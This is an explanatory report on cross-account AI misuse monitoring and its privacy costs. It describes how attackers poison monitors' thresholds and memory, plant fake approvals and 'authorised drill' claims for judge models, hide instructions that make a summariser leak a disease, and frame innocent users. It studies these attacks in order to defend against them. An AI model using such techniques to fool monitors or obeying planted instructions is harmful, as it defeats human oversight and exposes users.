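In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI announced a programme that gives people who defend computer systems fuller access to its models' security skills. By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individual applicants go through a government ID check, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains. Since September 1, 2026, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which makes an account harder to steal. Members without one return to standard access.

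In Sun and colleagues' terms, such a programme turns security professionals into a stable, recognisable group. OpenAI can then refuse a stranger's risky request with less chance of turning away a professional. This works for recognisably risky requests but does little against an attack made of ordinary ones, because no company can vet everyone who wants a login form or a script that sends email.

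Sun and colleagues also suggest limiting what customers can do with the answers, for example by restricting an agent's tools or keeping its code in a sandbox (a closed environment for running programs). An attacker can't combine the pieces elsewhere if the pieces never leave the sandbox. But most customers who ask for code want to use it elsewhere.

### Testing and reviewing suspects

Khilar proposes an experiment on accounts that a company already suspects. The company slows these accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, ordinary changes in traffic can't explain a consistent match between the slowdowns and the shifts in work. In simulations where the company had already flagged about half of a campaign's accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to the rest. It also flagged a legitimate team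 that shares a work queue in 82–98% of runs. The test takes 12 weeks and slows any innocent accounts in the suspect group.

Khilar recommends human review before any enforcement. Reviewers would at least start with a good list, because when the first version of the monitor caught a campaign in the earlier weeks, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were planted. But a person who only rereads the logs has no more evidence than the software had. Review helps most when the reviewer can learn something new, for instance by asking the customer what the project is, which a team running a benchmark could easily explain.

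US agencies have suggested that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know. Judging by Khilar's results, teams that benchmark models would be among the most likely to be wrongly suspected, and they might publish the wrong scores. The agencies recommend informing legitimate researchers, but a company would first have to work out which suspects are legitimate researchers.

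## Poisoning the monitor

A pooled monitor can mistakenly flag a team that is benchmarking models, and an attacker can cause such mistakes deliberately by poisoning the monitor, which means feeding it data meant to corrupt its thresholds, memory or judgments. Poisoning is possible because the monitor's data comes from the people it watches. Its thresholds are based on past traffic, its memory holds users' requests, and its judge model processes text that users wrote.

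The attacker may want to hide an attack or to get innocent users flagged:

| Part of the monitor | To hide an attack | To get innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Get harmful examples marked as harmless | Fill harmful examples with ordinary material |
| Picture of normal traffic | Make the attack look routine before it starts | Make ordinary users look unusual by comparison |
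| Memory | Bury or push out the evidence | Plant suspicious entries beside innocent requests |
| Judge model | Claim that someone approved the attack | Put attack-like text into an innocent user's session |

The two aims overlap, because an operator who gets too many false alarms may stop acting on them.

### Spam filters that learned from spam

This problem arose first in email filters, because many of them learn from mail that people have sorted into spam and legitimate messages. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) separates attacks that get spam delivered from attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail. It describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

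In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). Apart from an adjustment for words it has rarely seen, the score is

share of spam with the word ÷ (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

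Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "gasket" appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam, so its spam score is 0. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages that each contain an entire dictionary. "Gasket" now appears in 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, so its score jumps to 0.91. The score of a common word changes much less. For example, a word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages would go from 0.09 to 0.23. But most words are rare, so a few messages can corrupt the scores of most words.

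In tests on real mail, 101 such messages, about 1% of the training set, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The attacker's share of the text was much larger than 1%, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. Limiting how much text the filter learns from any one sender would have weakened the attack.

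Nelson and colleagues also tried to block particular messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification of it 60% of the time.

Every attack message in these tests really was spam, so checking the labels would not have helped. An AI company could have the same problem if it trains a classifier on sessions from banned accounts, because the attacker chose what else went into those sessions.

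Attackers can also supply false labels. Google has described spam groups that marked large amounts of their own mail as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. A company that retrains its monitor on appeals or complaints about refusals is vulnerable to the same attack. It can give more weight to accounts with a long record of accurate reports, but then it will learn little from honest new customers.

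Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that checks each message before the filter learns from it. They trained small filters with and without the message, compared their mistakes on 50 others, and discarded the message if it caused enough extra mistakes. This caught every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against attacks on particular messages, because the targeted mail hadn't arrived yet. Retraining for every example also takes much more computation for a large neural network than for a filter that counts words.

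The other defence reset the filter's thresholds after each round of training. Legitimate mail no longer went to the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail.

### Slowly changing what counts as normal

A monitor without labels can still learn what ordinary traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Ordinary traffic changes, so the operator has to update the monitor regularly, and an attacker can add traffic to the data used for each update.

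Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using records from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites. The detector learned the four strongest patterns in one week of traffic. In the second week, it raised an alarm whenever those patterns left too much of the traffic unexplained. The attacker wanted to flood a victim with data along one route in the second week, so they added uneven bursts of traffic to that route during the first week to make the detector learn that large swings there were normal.

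Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the route doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. A gradual attack worked better, with the detector missing half of the floods after the added traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks. The researchers call this the boiling frog strategy. Each update to the detector excluded traffic it had flagged, but the weekly changes were too small to be flagged.

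Khilar ran a similar attack on the monitors that look for distillation by comparing accounts' topics. These monitors subtract what was normal over the previous four weeks, then set their thresholds from scores in past weeks, called calibration weeks. The planted campaign grew steadily through eight calibration weeks instead of starting at full size. The table covers the 17 later weeks and the same versions of the monitor, which compare the size of accounts' deviations, compare only their direction, or examine up to 20 groups.

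| Version of the monitor | Caught when the campaign starts suddenly | Caught after eight weeks of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 98% | 32% |
| Up to 20 groups | 89% | 0% |
| Size, threshold from all past weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Size, threshold from the last eight weeks | 79% | 32% |

The direction version was the best detector overall, but it still lost two thirds of its detections. Khilar considers gradual poisoning the most serious threat to all of these detectors.

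### Three contaminated windows in 200

Much of the damage comes from how the monitor sets its threshold. Suppose it has scores from 200 past windows, each covering a group of accounts in one week, and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of windows. The monitor then sets the threshold so that only two of the 200 scores are above it.

If three of those windows already contain the campaign and have the highest scores, they can't all be above the threshold. The threshold must therefore be at least as high as the lowest of the three scores, even if the other 197 windows are clean. The campaign then sets off an alarm only if it scores higher than at least one of its own earlier windows.

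A longer history therefore offers less protection than one might expect. To keep eight contaminated weeks below 1% of the history, a company would need more than 800 weeks of records, or about 15 years. If only the last two of the eight weeks scored high enough to matter, it would still need almost four years of records.

The planted accounts were a large share of all accounts in these tests, so they influenced the monitor's estimate of normal traffic unusually strongly. On a large service, 50 accounts would barely change the average that the monitor subtracts. They could still raise the threshold if the monitor picked them as the most distinctive group in enough past windows, because the threshold depends on that group's score, not its share of traffic.

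### Old copies, medians and caps

A company can keep a frozen copy of its baseline for normal traffic from before the campaign began. Khilar tried this on the earlier weeks of data, where gradual growth had cut one detector's catch rate from 95% to 12%. The frozen copy raised the catch rate to 44%, but with false alarms in 5.2% of harmless windows instead of the intended 1%. Old copies go out of date as people ask about new things. In another test, thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks.

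Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies beside the updated ones and checking how the thresholds drift. Software may not be able to do this alone, since a test that looked for a growing gap between the old and new versions found only 3% of gradual campaigns. Very few past windows set the threshold, so a person could inspect them directly. But that person might not recognize a campaign, because a distiller's maths questions can look just like a legitimate benchmark.

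Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) countered their own attack in *ANTIDOTE* with robust statistics, which a few extreme values can't move far. If an attacker changes the 12 to 112 in the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the average jumps from 10 to 30 and the standard deviation from 1.4 to 41. The median stays at 10, and the median distance from the median, a robust measure of spread, stays at 1.

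The new detector learned its patterns from robust measures of this kind and used a threshold that allowed for more frequent large departures in normal traffic. With moderate poisoning, the original detector performed close to random guessing, while the robust one kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally on this network.

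A median works as long as less than half of the data is contaminated, but the 99th percentile that sets a 1% threshold can only tolerate contamination of about 1%. A company could calculate its threshold from the median and typical spread instead, but it would then have to assume how far the most unusual harmless groups stray from the rest, and those groups vary a lot. A class of students with a deadline might be far outside the typical spread. A robust method could flag that class because it limits how much extreme data can affect the threshold, whether the data comes from an attacker or a harmless group.

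Another defence is to limit how much any one account contributes. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines a detector that flags anything too far from the average of normal traffic. It finds that poisoning works well for an unconstrained attacker, but that constraints such as limits on the attacker's control over the traffic can make it arbitrarily difficult.

Suppose an attacker supplies 100 of the 1,000 requests behind an average, all at the edge of what the monitor accepts. These requests move the average 10% of the way towards that edge, and the attacker can go further after the next update. If each account may supply at most five requests, one account can move the average only 0.5% of the way. An attacker with 20 accounts can still move it 10% of the way, so the cap mostly makes poisoning harder by requiring more accounts. The cap also means the monitor learns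 less from large customers, whose ordinary work may then look unusual.

Giving accounts equal weight also makes it harder for an attacker to choose which accounts get caught. In one of Khilar's tests, five of a campaign's 50 accounts sent its most distinctive requests. The version that compares the size of deviations raised an alarm 92% of the time, but it flagged those five accounts and none of the other 45. A company that banned the five might have thought it had stopped the campaign. The direction version, which gives every account the same weight, flagged 49–59% of the other 45 on the later data.

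### Planted entries in memory

Attackers can poison a monitor that stores suspicious requests even if it is never retrained. Brown and colleagues' monitor keeps the most suspicious requests, which makes it hard for an attacker to push them out by flooding the monitor with others, but easier to plant alarming ones. For example, someone could send alarming requests about a company's servers that end up in the same cluster as requests from the company's own engineers. When an engineer then asks for a routine audit, the judge model evaluates that request alongside what looks like an attack in progress.

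This kind of harm can happen without anyone planning it, as it did when ambiguous requests lingered in memory during the two-month exercise. The fixes that followed don't stop an attacker who writes several different alarming requests.

An operator could count at most one entry per account towards the evidence for calling the judge, and let old entries expire. In the earlier example, where the rule required three suspicious entries, an attacker would then need three accounts to set the trap. But the cap would discard evidence when a real attacker uses only one or two accounts, and expiry would help an attacker who can wait.

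Strangers can still contaminate a record kept separately for each user, though it is harder. Magnet's inventory records what a user's agent has produced. If an outsider's planted instruction makes the agent produce part of a phishing kit, that part will appear in the innocent user's inventory. Someone using a stolen key can also add false entries to the owner's inventory. An operator can remove false entries later if it stores where each one came from, including any web page the agent had just read, but this means keeping more data about every user.

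### Text written for the judge

A judge model reads text that the suspect may have written, so the suspect can use that text to address the model directly. In Brown and colleagues' exercise, participants planted fake approvals and fake results from other safety classifiers in their sessions. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%).

The participants knew how the monitor worked and attacked successive versions of it, so the 82% figure doesn't show how well the final version works or how well the monitor would do against ordinary criminals. The figure also isn't especially reassuring, because an attacker can try again. However, failed attempts can stay in the monitor's memory and count against later ones.

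Pooling sessions into one log also creates a weakness that a per-session judge doesn't have. Messages that each look like a harmless request to the agent can form an instruction to the judge once the monitor joins them, such as an instruction to disregard earlier safety notes. Azarafrooz calls this a "category hazard" and doesn't measure how often it works. Three of the 26 attack types in CSTM-Bench can use it, and the judge that read the full log flagged all three in their original form. The benchmark therefore gives a good reason to test for this weakness but no evidence that it often defeats a judge.

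An attacker can also try to explain the evidence away afterwards. Some histories in CSTM-Bench end with a session in which the attacker claims that everything before it was an authorised security drill and asks the reviewer to withdraw the alert. Azarafrooz counts a withdrawn alert as a missed attack, because the claim arrives the same way the attack did and the monitor can't verify it. The benchmark's rewritten attacks made similar claims from start to finish, presenting sessions as approved tests or rehearsals, and judges often accepted them.

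A monitor should therefore accept permission only from records that the user can't write, such as a list of security tests agreed in advance. Legitimate testers who forget to register will get blocked, and someone has to maintain the list.

The broader defence is to treat every transcript as untrusted data. The monitor's software can mark where each transcript begins and ends, prompt the judge to ignore any instructions inside it, and accept only answers in a fixed format. These steps help, but a model may still follow instructions it was told to ignore.

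A stricter design gives each session to a separate reader model, which fills in fixed fields such as the target, the tools used and whether the action succeeded. The final judge receives only those fields. Text fragments from different sessions therefore never appear together, and a message that misleads one reader corrupts only that session's fields. As with summaries, the judge can't use any detail that the fields leave out. Magnet works in roughly this way, using yes-or-no answers about the agent's outputs. An attacker can still try to influence those answers by getting the agent to repeat text the attacker has chosen.

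Azarafrooz argues that a short list of messages avoids the joining problem because the judge never reads the complete log. This is plausible when most of the fragments look ordinary and are left off the list. But the list selects messages for being unusual, so it could also bring odd fragments together by dropping the harmless text between them. That possibility would need its own test.

### Bans that an attacker wants

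Most of these studies test whether an attack can avoid detection. Getting a chosen person flagged may be easier, because the attacker doesn't need to complete any harmful task and only has to produce suspicious activity that the monitor will group with that person's.

How easily an attacker can frame a rival depends on which links the monitoring company uses to group accounts. Anyone can copy a prompt template, ask about the rival's servers or imitate a writing style, but it is much harder to pay with the rival's card or log in from its laptops. The monitoring company can use easily copied links to decide which accounts to examine, and require at least one link that outsiders can't easily fake before it bans a whole group. Careful attackers avoid leaving links that are hard to fake, so the company will have to leave some real campaigns running under closer watch.

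Planted web text could also make innocent users look guilty. If thousands of agents read an instruction to steal passwords and ignore it, a monitor that judges the content of conversations instead of the agents' actions may flag all of their users.

Human review before a ban can catch such errors, but these monitors make many mistakes even when nobody is trying to cause them. In Khilar's crowds of 5,000 to about 7,500 accounts, slowing down every account in a flagged group would slow an estimated 16 to 42 legitimate accounts per detection. On a service with 100,000 accounts, the version that examines up to 20 groups would flag about 160 harmless accounts a week, based on the false alarm rate measured on whole weeks of later data. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take about 53 hours a week, not counting time spent on real campaigns.

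An attacker could add to that workload deliberately. Nelson and colleagues expected victims of their dictionary attack to switch off the spam filter, which would let all the spam through. Overworked reviewers might similarly approve bans without reading the evidence, or dismiss alarms that look like earlier false ones. Limiting how many alarms each cluster can send to reviewers would protect their time, but a real attack in a noisy cluster would then wait longer for review.

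Review also gives a real attacker more time. A company can limit what the attacker does in that time by pausing only risky requests, such as network scans, until someone has checked the account. An innocent customer would lose a few hours of one kind of work instead of the whole account, and an attacker who wanted a rival banned would gain much less.

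## The privacy costs of pooling users' sessions

Removing a planted entry from a monitor's memory requires knowing where it came from, which means keeping more data about every user. Pooling in general requires keeping more data. A per-session monitor can score a conversation and discard the text, but a pooled monitor must keep something from everyone, because nobody knows in advance which conversations will turn out to be part of an attack.

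Suppose a woman asks an AI model about divorce law one week, house prices the next, and then how to recover deleted messages from a phone. Each question is ordinary, but together they suggest that she is planning to leave her husband and thinks he is hiding something. A monitor that pools sessions can piece together information about a user much as a mosaic attack pieces together information about an organisation.

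When a company pools sessions across users, a user who asks how to recover messages may look suspicious because several stalkers have asked the same thing. She can't easily defend herself, because the company can't show her the evidence without exposing other people's conversations.

Stored conversations can also be used for purposes other than detecting misuse. A company that keeps them to catch hackers can later search them for competitors or critics, and thieves and courts can seek them too. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not affect business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping their data, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

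### Retention terms for the strongest models

Under a zero data retention contract, the AI company keeps neither the prompt nor the reply after processing them. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its strongest models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company keeps these models' prompts and replies for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

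By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. Automated systems scan it, and a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that the systems flag. Each time they do, the system records it in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already kept those conversations.

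Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the change would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. In August OpenAI promised to keep zero retention for eligible API customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions without showing them to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets business customers keep the monitoring records in their own cloud storage. Until that system is ready, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models, according to its *Covered Models*.

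| Arrangement | Who stores the text | What the AI company's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero retention | Nobody | No conversations |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Flagged conversations |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | No conversations, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI using encryption keys that the customer controls | The type and severity of the risk |

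OpenAI's only exception to zero retention is that it keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that consumer ChatGPT users get neither zero retention nor the new system.

Customer-held records work well when the whole attack happens inside one customer's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the example of stolen credentials, which are hard to spot without a record of normal activity. The system it describes sends warnings to the customer, whose security staff must investigate them. This makes sense for a bank whose key was stolen, but it would tip off a customer that was itself the attacker.

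Campaigns spread over several customers are harder to detect this way. To compare unrelated customers, the software must either read their records together or take some information out of each. Both companies say they want to detect activity across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement how the software compares records held by different customers.

The software could run inside protected hardware that prevents even the machine's operator from reading the data, a technique called confidential computing. A related technique, remote attestation, lets customers check which program is running there. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, recommends both but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Updates are a problem because customers who have checked one version must decide whether to trust the next.

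Thirty days is also a short time for catching a patient attacker. In the earlier example, a campaign running six sessions a week took about six weeks to detect, so the text of the first sessions would be gone by then. The monitor could keep only the running total of evidence, a single number that reveals very little about a user. But once the underlying conversations are deleted, that number is of little use to a judge model or to an innocent customer making an appeal.

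### Clio's safeguards

A company can also limit what its staff see by giving them summaries instead of conversations. Clio, Anthropic's tool for clustering conversations, has four safeguards in the version used for research:

1. The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private details.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations.
3. The model that describes each cluster also leaves out private details.
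4. An auditor model rates each description from 1 (could identify a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that fail.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these safeguards on 5,000 conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the original conversations and 1.5% of the summaries. It rated nearly all the cluster descriptions 5 and none below 4. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, the auditor was right 98% of the time. But because the main test relied on the auditor at every stage, it could not detect any kind of private information that the auditor tends to overlook.

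*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit such a blind spot. In the paper's main test, the attacker knows a person's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person asked about. If Clio's minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that mention those details. When the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio keeps it. Instructions hidden in the planted conversations tell the summarising model to include the disease in its description of the cluster.

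The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using 100 synthetic medical conversations mixed one at a time with 1,000 real chats. An attacker who guessed only when the description clearly gave the answer extracted the disease in 65% of cases with Qwen models and 17% with Claude models, and nearly all of these guesses were correct. Larger collections gave better protection. An attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against the Claude version in 26% of cases among 1,000 chats, but only 2% among 100,000.

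Clio's auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score. Its rationale was that age, sex and common illnesses don't identify anyone. That is true of each detail alone, but the combination can identify a person.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company had specialists at Imperial College London test real summaries before it published them in August 2026. The specialists spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. It considers planted conversations possible but impractical, partly because it draws a random sample and reveals the dates only afterwards.

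Sampling is good protection for any particular person, because the attack works only if the sample includes the target's conversation as well as enough planted ones. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the target's has a 0.1% chance of being included, however many the attacker plants. Annamalai and colleagues object that malicious actors have already sent Claude millions of conversations, but that volume would only help an attacker get enough planted conversations into the sample. Sampling gives less protection against an attacker who would be happy to expose anyone.

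A bigger limitation is that Anthropic switches off two of the four safeguards when it uses Clio to look for misuse. Safety investigations have no minimum cluster size and no privacy auditor, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts, which they need to do in order to ban anyone. Anthropic instead protects users by limiting who can see the results and by not punishing anyone automatically on the basis of a cluster alone. The tests described above don't measure how well either protection works.

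### Differential privacy and small campaigns

Clio's safeguards work only if the models follow their instructions. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour. It limits how much any one record can change the results, usually by adding random noise to counts. In its simplest form, the guarantee is:

chance of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without it

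The same holds if "with" and "without" are swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record changes the chance of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11, so the results reveal very little about that record.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is an alternative to Clio with this kind of guarantee. It adds noise when choosing cluster centres, measuring cluster sizes and counting keywords from a fixed list. A language model then writes each cluster's description from the keywords alone. This protects against both accidental leaks and instructions hidden in a conversation.

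The noise also removes useful detail. With no noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio. Coverage fell to 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, where the number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting has a total ε of about 5, which means that adding or removing one conversation can change the chance of a result by a factor of up to about 148. The guarantee applies to single conversations, so it is much weaker for someone who has had fifty.

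For published statistics, this trade-off may still be worthwhile. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google researchers used Urania to study image generation, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five differentially private methods. The trade-off is different when looking for attackers, because differential privacy gives a small attack campaign the same protection as any other small group.

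Suppose a monitor protects all of an account's sessions as one record, and K accounts form a campaign. Start with the traffic without the campaign and add its accounts one at a time. Each addition can multiply the chance of an alarm by at most e^ε, so after K additions:

chance of an alarm with the campaign ≤ e^(Kε) × false-alarm rate

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the highest possible chance of an alarm is:

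| Accounts in the campaign | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 1.35% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.65% | No useful limit |
| 20 | 7.4% | No useful limit |
| 50 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

For five accounts at ε = 0.1, the calculation is e^0.5 × 1%, or 1.65%, so the monitor is barely more likely to raise an alarm during the campaign than without it. For 50 accounts, the formula gives 148%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit on the chance of an alarm. The privacy guarantee no longer prevents the monitor from catching a campaign of that size, though the monitor may still miss it.

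Detecting a campaign across accounts resembles Wald's test, which raises an alarm at the 1% level when the total log-likelihood ratio reaches about 4.6. Under differential privacy, each account can add at most ε to that total. At ε = 0.1, the monitor therefore needs about 46 accounts to detect a campaign reliably, however obvious the attack is.

A company could choose ε = 1 and detect smaller campaigns, but the privacy loss adds up each time it runs the monitor on the same people. Ten weekly runs at ε = 1 give a total of 10, which guarantees little privacy. The guarantee also makes it nearly impossible to name suspects. If the monitor would name a particular account 1% of the time without seeing its sessions, at ε = 0.1 it can name that account at most 1.1% of the time after seeing them. A differentially private monitor could warn of large-scale distillation, but investigators would need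 data with weaker privacy protection to find out who was responsible.

### What a refusal can reveal

A shared monitor can leak information even if nobody sees its records, because its decisions depend on them. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes such leaks. Some image classifiers have detectors that store earlier queries and reject near-copies, to stop attackers who probe the classifier with small variations. If all users share that store, someone can submit an image and learn from a rejection that another person has already submitted it.

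The same work found a similar leak in filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data. Such a filter can reveal secrets that the model never memorised, because a blocked answer confirms that the attacker's guess is in the data.

A monitor that pools agent sessions could leak in the same way. Suppose someone opens a new account and asks for a list of one company's login pages, then makes the same request about a similar company. If the monitor refuses only the first request, other people have probably been asking about that company. The company may have hired security testers, or other attackers may be targeting it. An attacker could also use this test to find out whether the monitor still has a record of their earlier sessions.

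A single refusal is weak evidence, because judge models make mistakes and the two companies may differ in other ways. Repeating the test would help, but in a monitor like the one Brown and colleagues built, each attempt can add another suspicious entry to the cluster, so the attacker's own requests may cause the next refusal.

An operator could reduce the leak by sending borderline cases to a reviewer instead of refusing them immediately. The attacker would then learn less from each request, but a real attack would have more time to continue. Giving every customer a separate memory would stop leaks between customers, but it would also prevent the monitor from finding campaigns that span several customers.

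### EU and US law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts pooled monitoring but doesn't ban it. Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specific purposes, use no more than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. Article 6 allows processing without consent for a "legitimate interest", unless people's own rights and interests outweigh it. The regulation's introductory text (recital 47) names fraud prevention as one such interest.

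A company could plausibly use these rules to justify keeping 30 days of records to catch hackers. Keeping every conversation for years in case it proves useful would be harder to defend. Searching the records for an unrelated purpose would also be harder to defend, because the company would normally have to show that the new purpose was compatible with the original one.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human review. Losing an account might count as a significant effect for a freelance programmer who depends on it. A token human check may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender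 relies heavily on it. A pooled monitor's suspicion score could also count as one if reviewers nearly always follow it.

Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, data is anonymous only if nobody can use it to single out a person, link it to other records about them or infer something specific about them. Anthropic says it applies these criteria to the Clio summaries it publishes. A monitor's working memory probably wouldn't meet them, even if it held only embeddings and account numbers. Pham and colleagues recognised many coding-agent users from embeddings of what they wrote.

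Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, which gives them a reason to monitor more. But it doesn't specifically call for pooling users' sessions, and the Act leaves the GDPR's requirements in place.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that promised zero retention and secretly kept logs could face legal action. California's Consumer Privacy Act requires retention to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. The act also lets a company refuse a deletion request if it needs the data for security.

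The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when communications providers may disclose what their customers write, with an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. Police generally need a warrant to get the content, and they can make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek one. How far the law covers conversations with an AI model is unsettled.

### Sharing evidence between services

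Because attackers spread their work over several AI companies, each company may hold only part of the evidence. Sharing users' prompts would be the simplest remedy, but also the worst for privacy. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) propose in *BinaryShield* that services share fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead. They designed the system for separate services within one company, such as a consumer chatbot and a business assistant whose data the company must keep apart.

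BinaryShield makes a fingerprint in four steps:

1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. It turns the remaining text into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. It replaces each positive number with 1 and every other number with 0.
4. It flips each of these bits at random with probability 1/(e^α + 1), where α sets the level of privacy.

Other services compare the fingerprint with those of their own stored prompts and report only the number of matches. At α = 2, BinaryShield flips about 92 of the fingerprint's 768 bits (12%). In a balanced test on reworded attacks, it scored an F1 of 94%, compared with 77% for an older fingerprinting method. In a more realistic search among mostly harmless prompts, it found the right match 79% of the time, 93% as often as a search with unprotected embeddings.

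The random flips give each bit differential privacy, but the guarantee for the whole fingerprint is far weaker. With 768 bits at α = 2 each, the worst-case total is ε = 1,536, and even ε = 5 is weak. Two random fingerprints differ in about 384 bits, whereas a prompt's noisy fingerprint differs from its original in only about 92. Someone who guesses what a person wrote can therefore compute the guess's fingerprint and check whether it closely matches the noisy one. Gill and colleagues make it hard to reconstruct an unknown prompt, but confirming a guess is much easier because the system is designed to recognise similar prompts.

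AI companies already share some information about threats. OpenAI (2025) lists the Frontier Model Forum and the Tech Coalition among its industry partners. Members of the Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Tech Coalition runs a programme called Lantern, through which online platforms share signals of child sexual exploitation, such as linked usernames and email addresses. A company that receives a signal is supposed to do its own investigation of the account instead of treating the signal as proof.

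The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to encourage this kind of exchange for computer attacks. It protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, if they first remove personal information they know is not directly related to the attack. The act originally ran until September 2025, and its protection has since depended on Congress extending it. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, so a company might be protected when it shares evidence of a hacking campaign but not of distillation through ordinary consumer accounts.

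### The Dutch banks' joint monitor

In 2020 five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland, or TMNL, to look for money laundering across their combined records. A criminal who moves money through several banks can look harmless to each of them, just as a split attack can look harmless to each AI company. TMNL started with business customers and replaced identifying details with codes before comparing their payments. If it found a suspicious pattern, the banks involved could investigate their own customers.

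The Dutch government proposed a law that would have given banks' joint monitoring a firmer legal basis and extended it to ordinary people's payments. In 2022 the country's data protection authority urged the government to drop the plan, warning that it would amount to mass surveillance. The authority objected to examining almost everyone's payments to find a few criminals, since payments can reveal a person's health, religion or politics. It also feared that people wrongly marked as risky could lose access to banking altogether, because every bank would act on the same suspicion.

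Article 75 of the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation takes a narrower approach. From July 2027, it will allow banks to share information in supervised partnerships, mainly about customers who already show signs of higher risk. A bank must assess another bank's information before acting on it against a customer. TMNL depended on comparing everyone's payments to discover who was risky, and in 2024 the banks announced that they would wind it down in that form.

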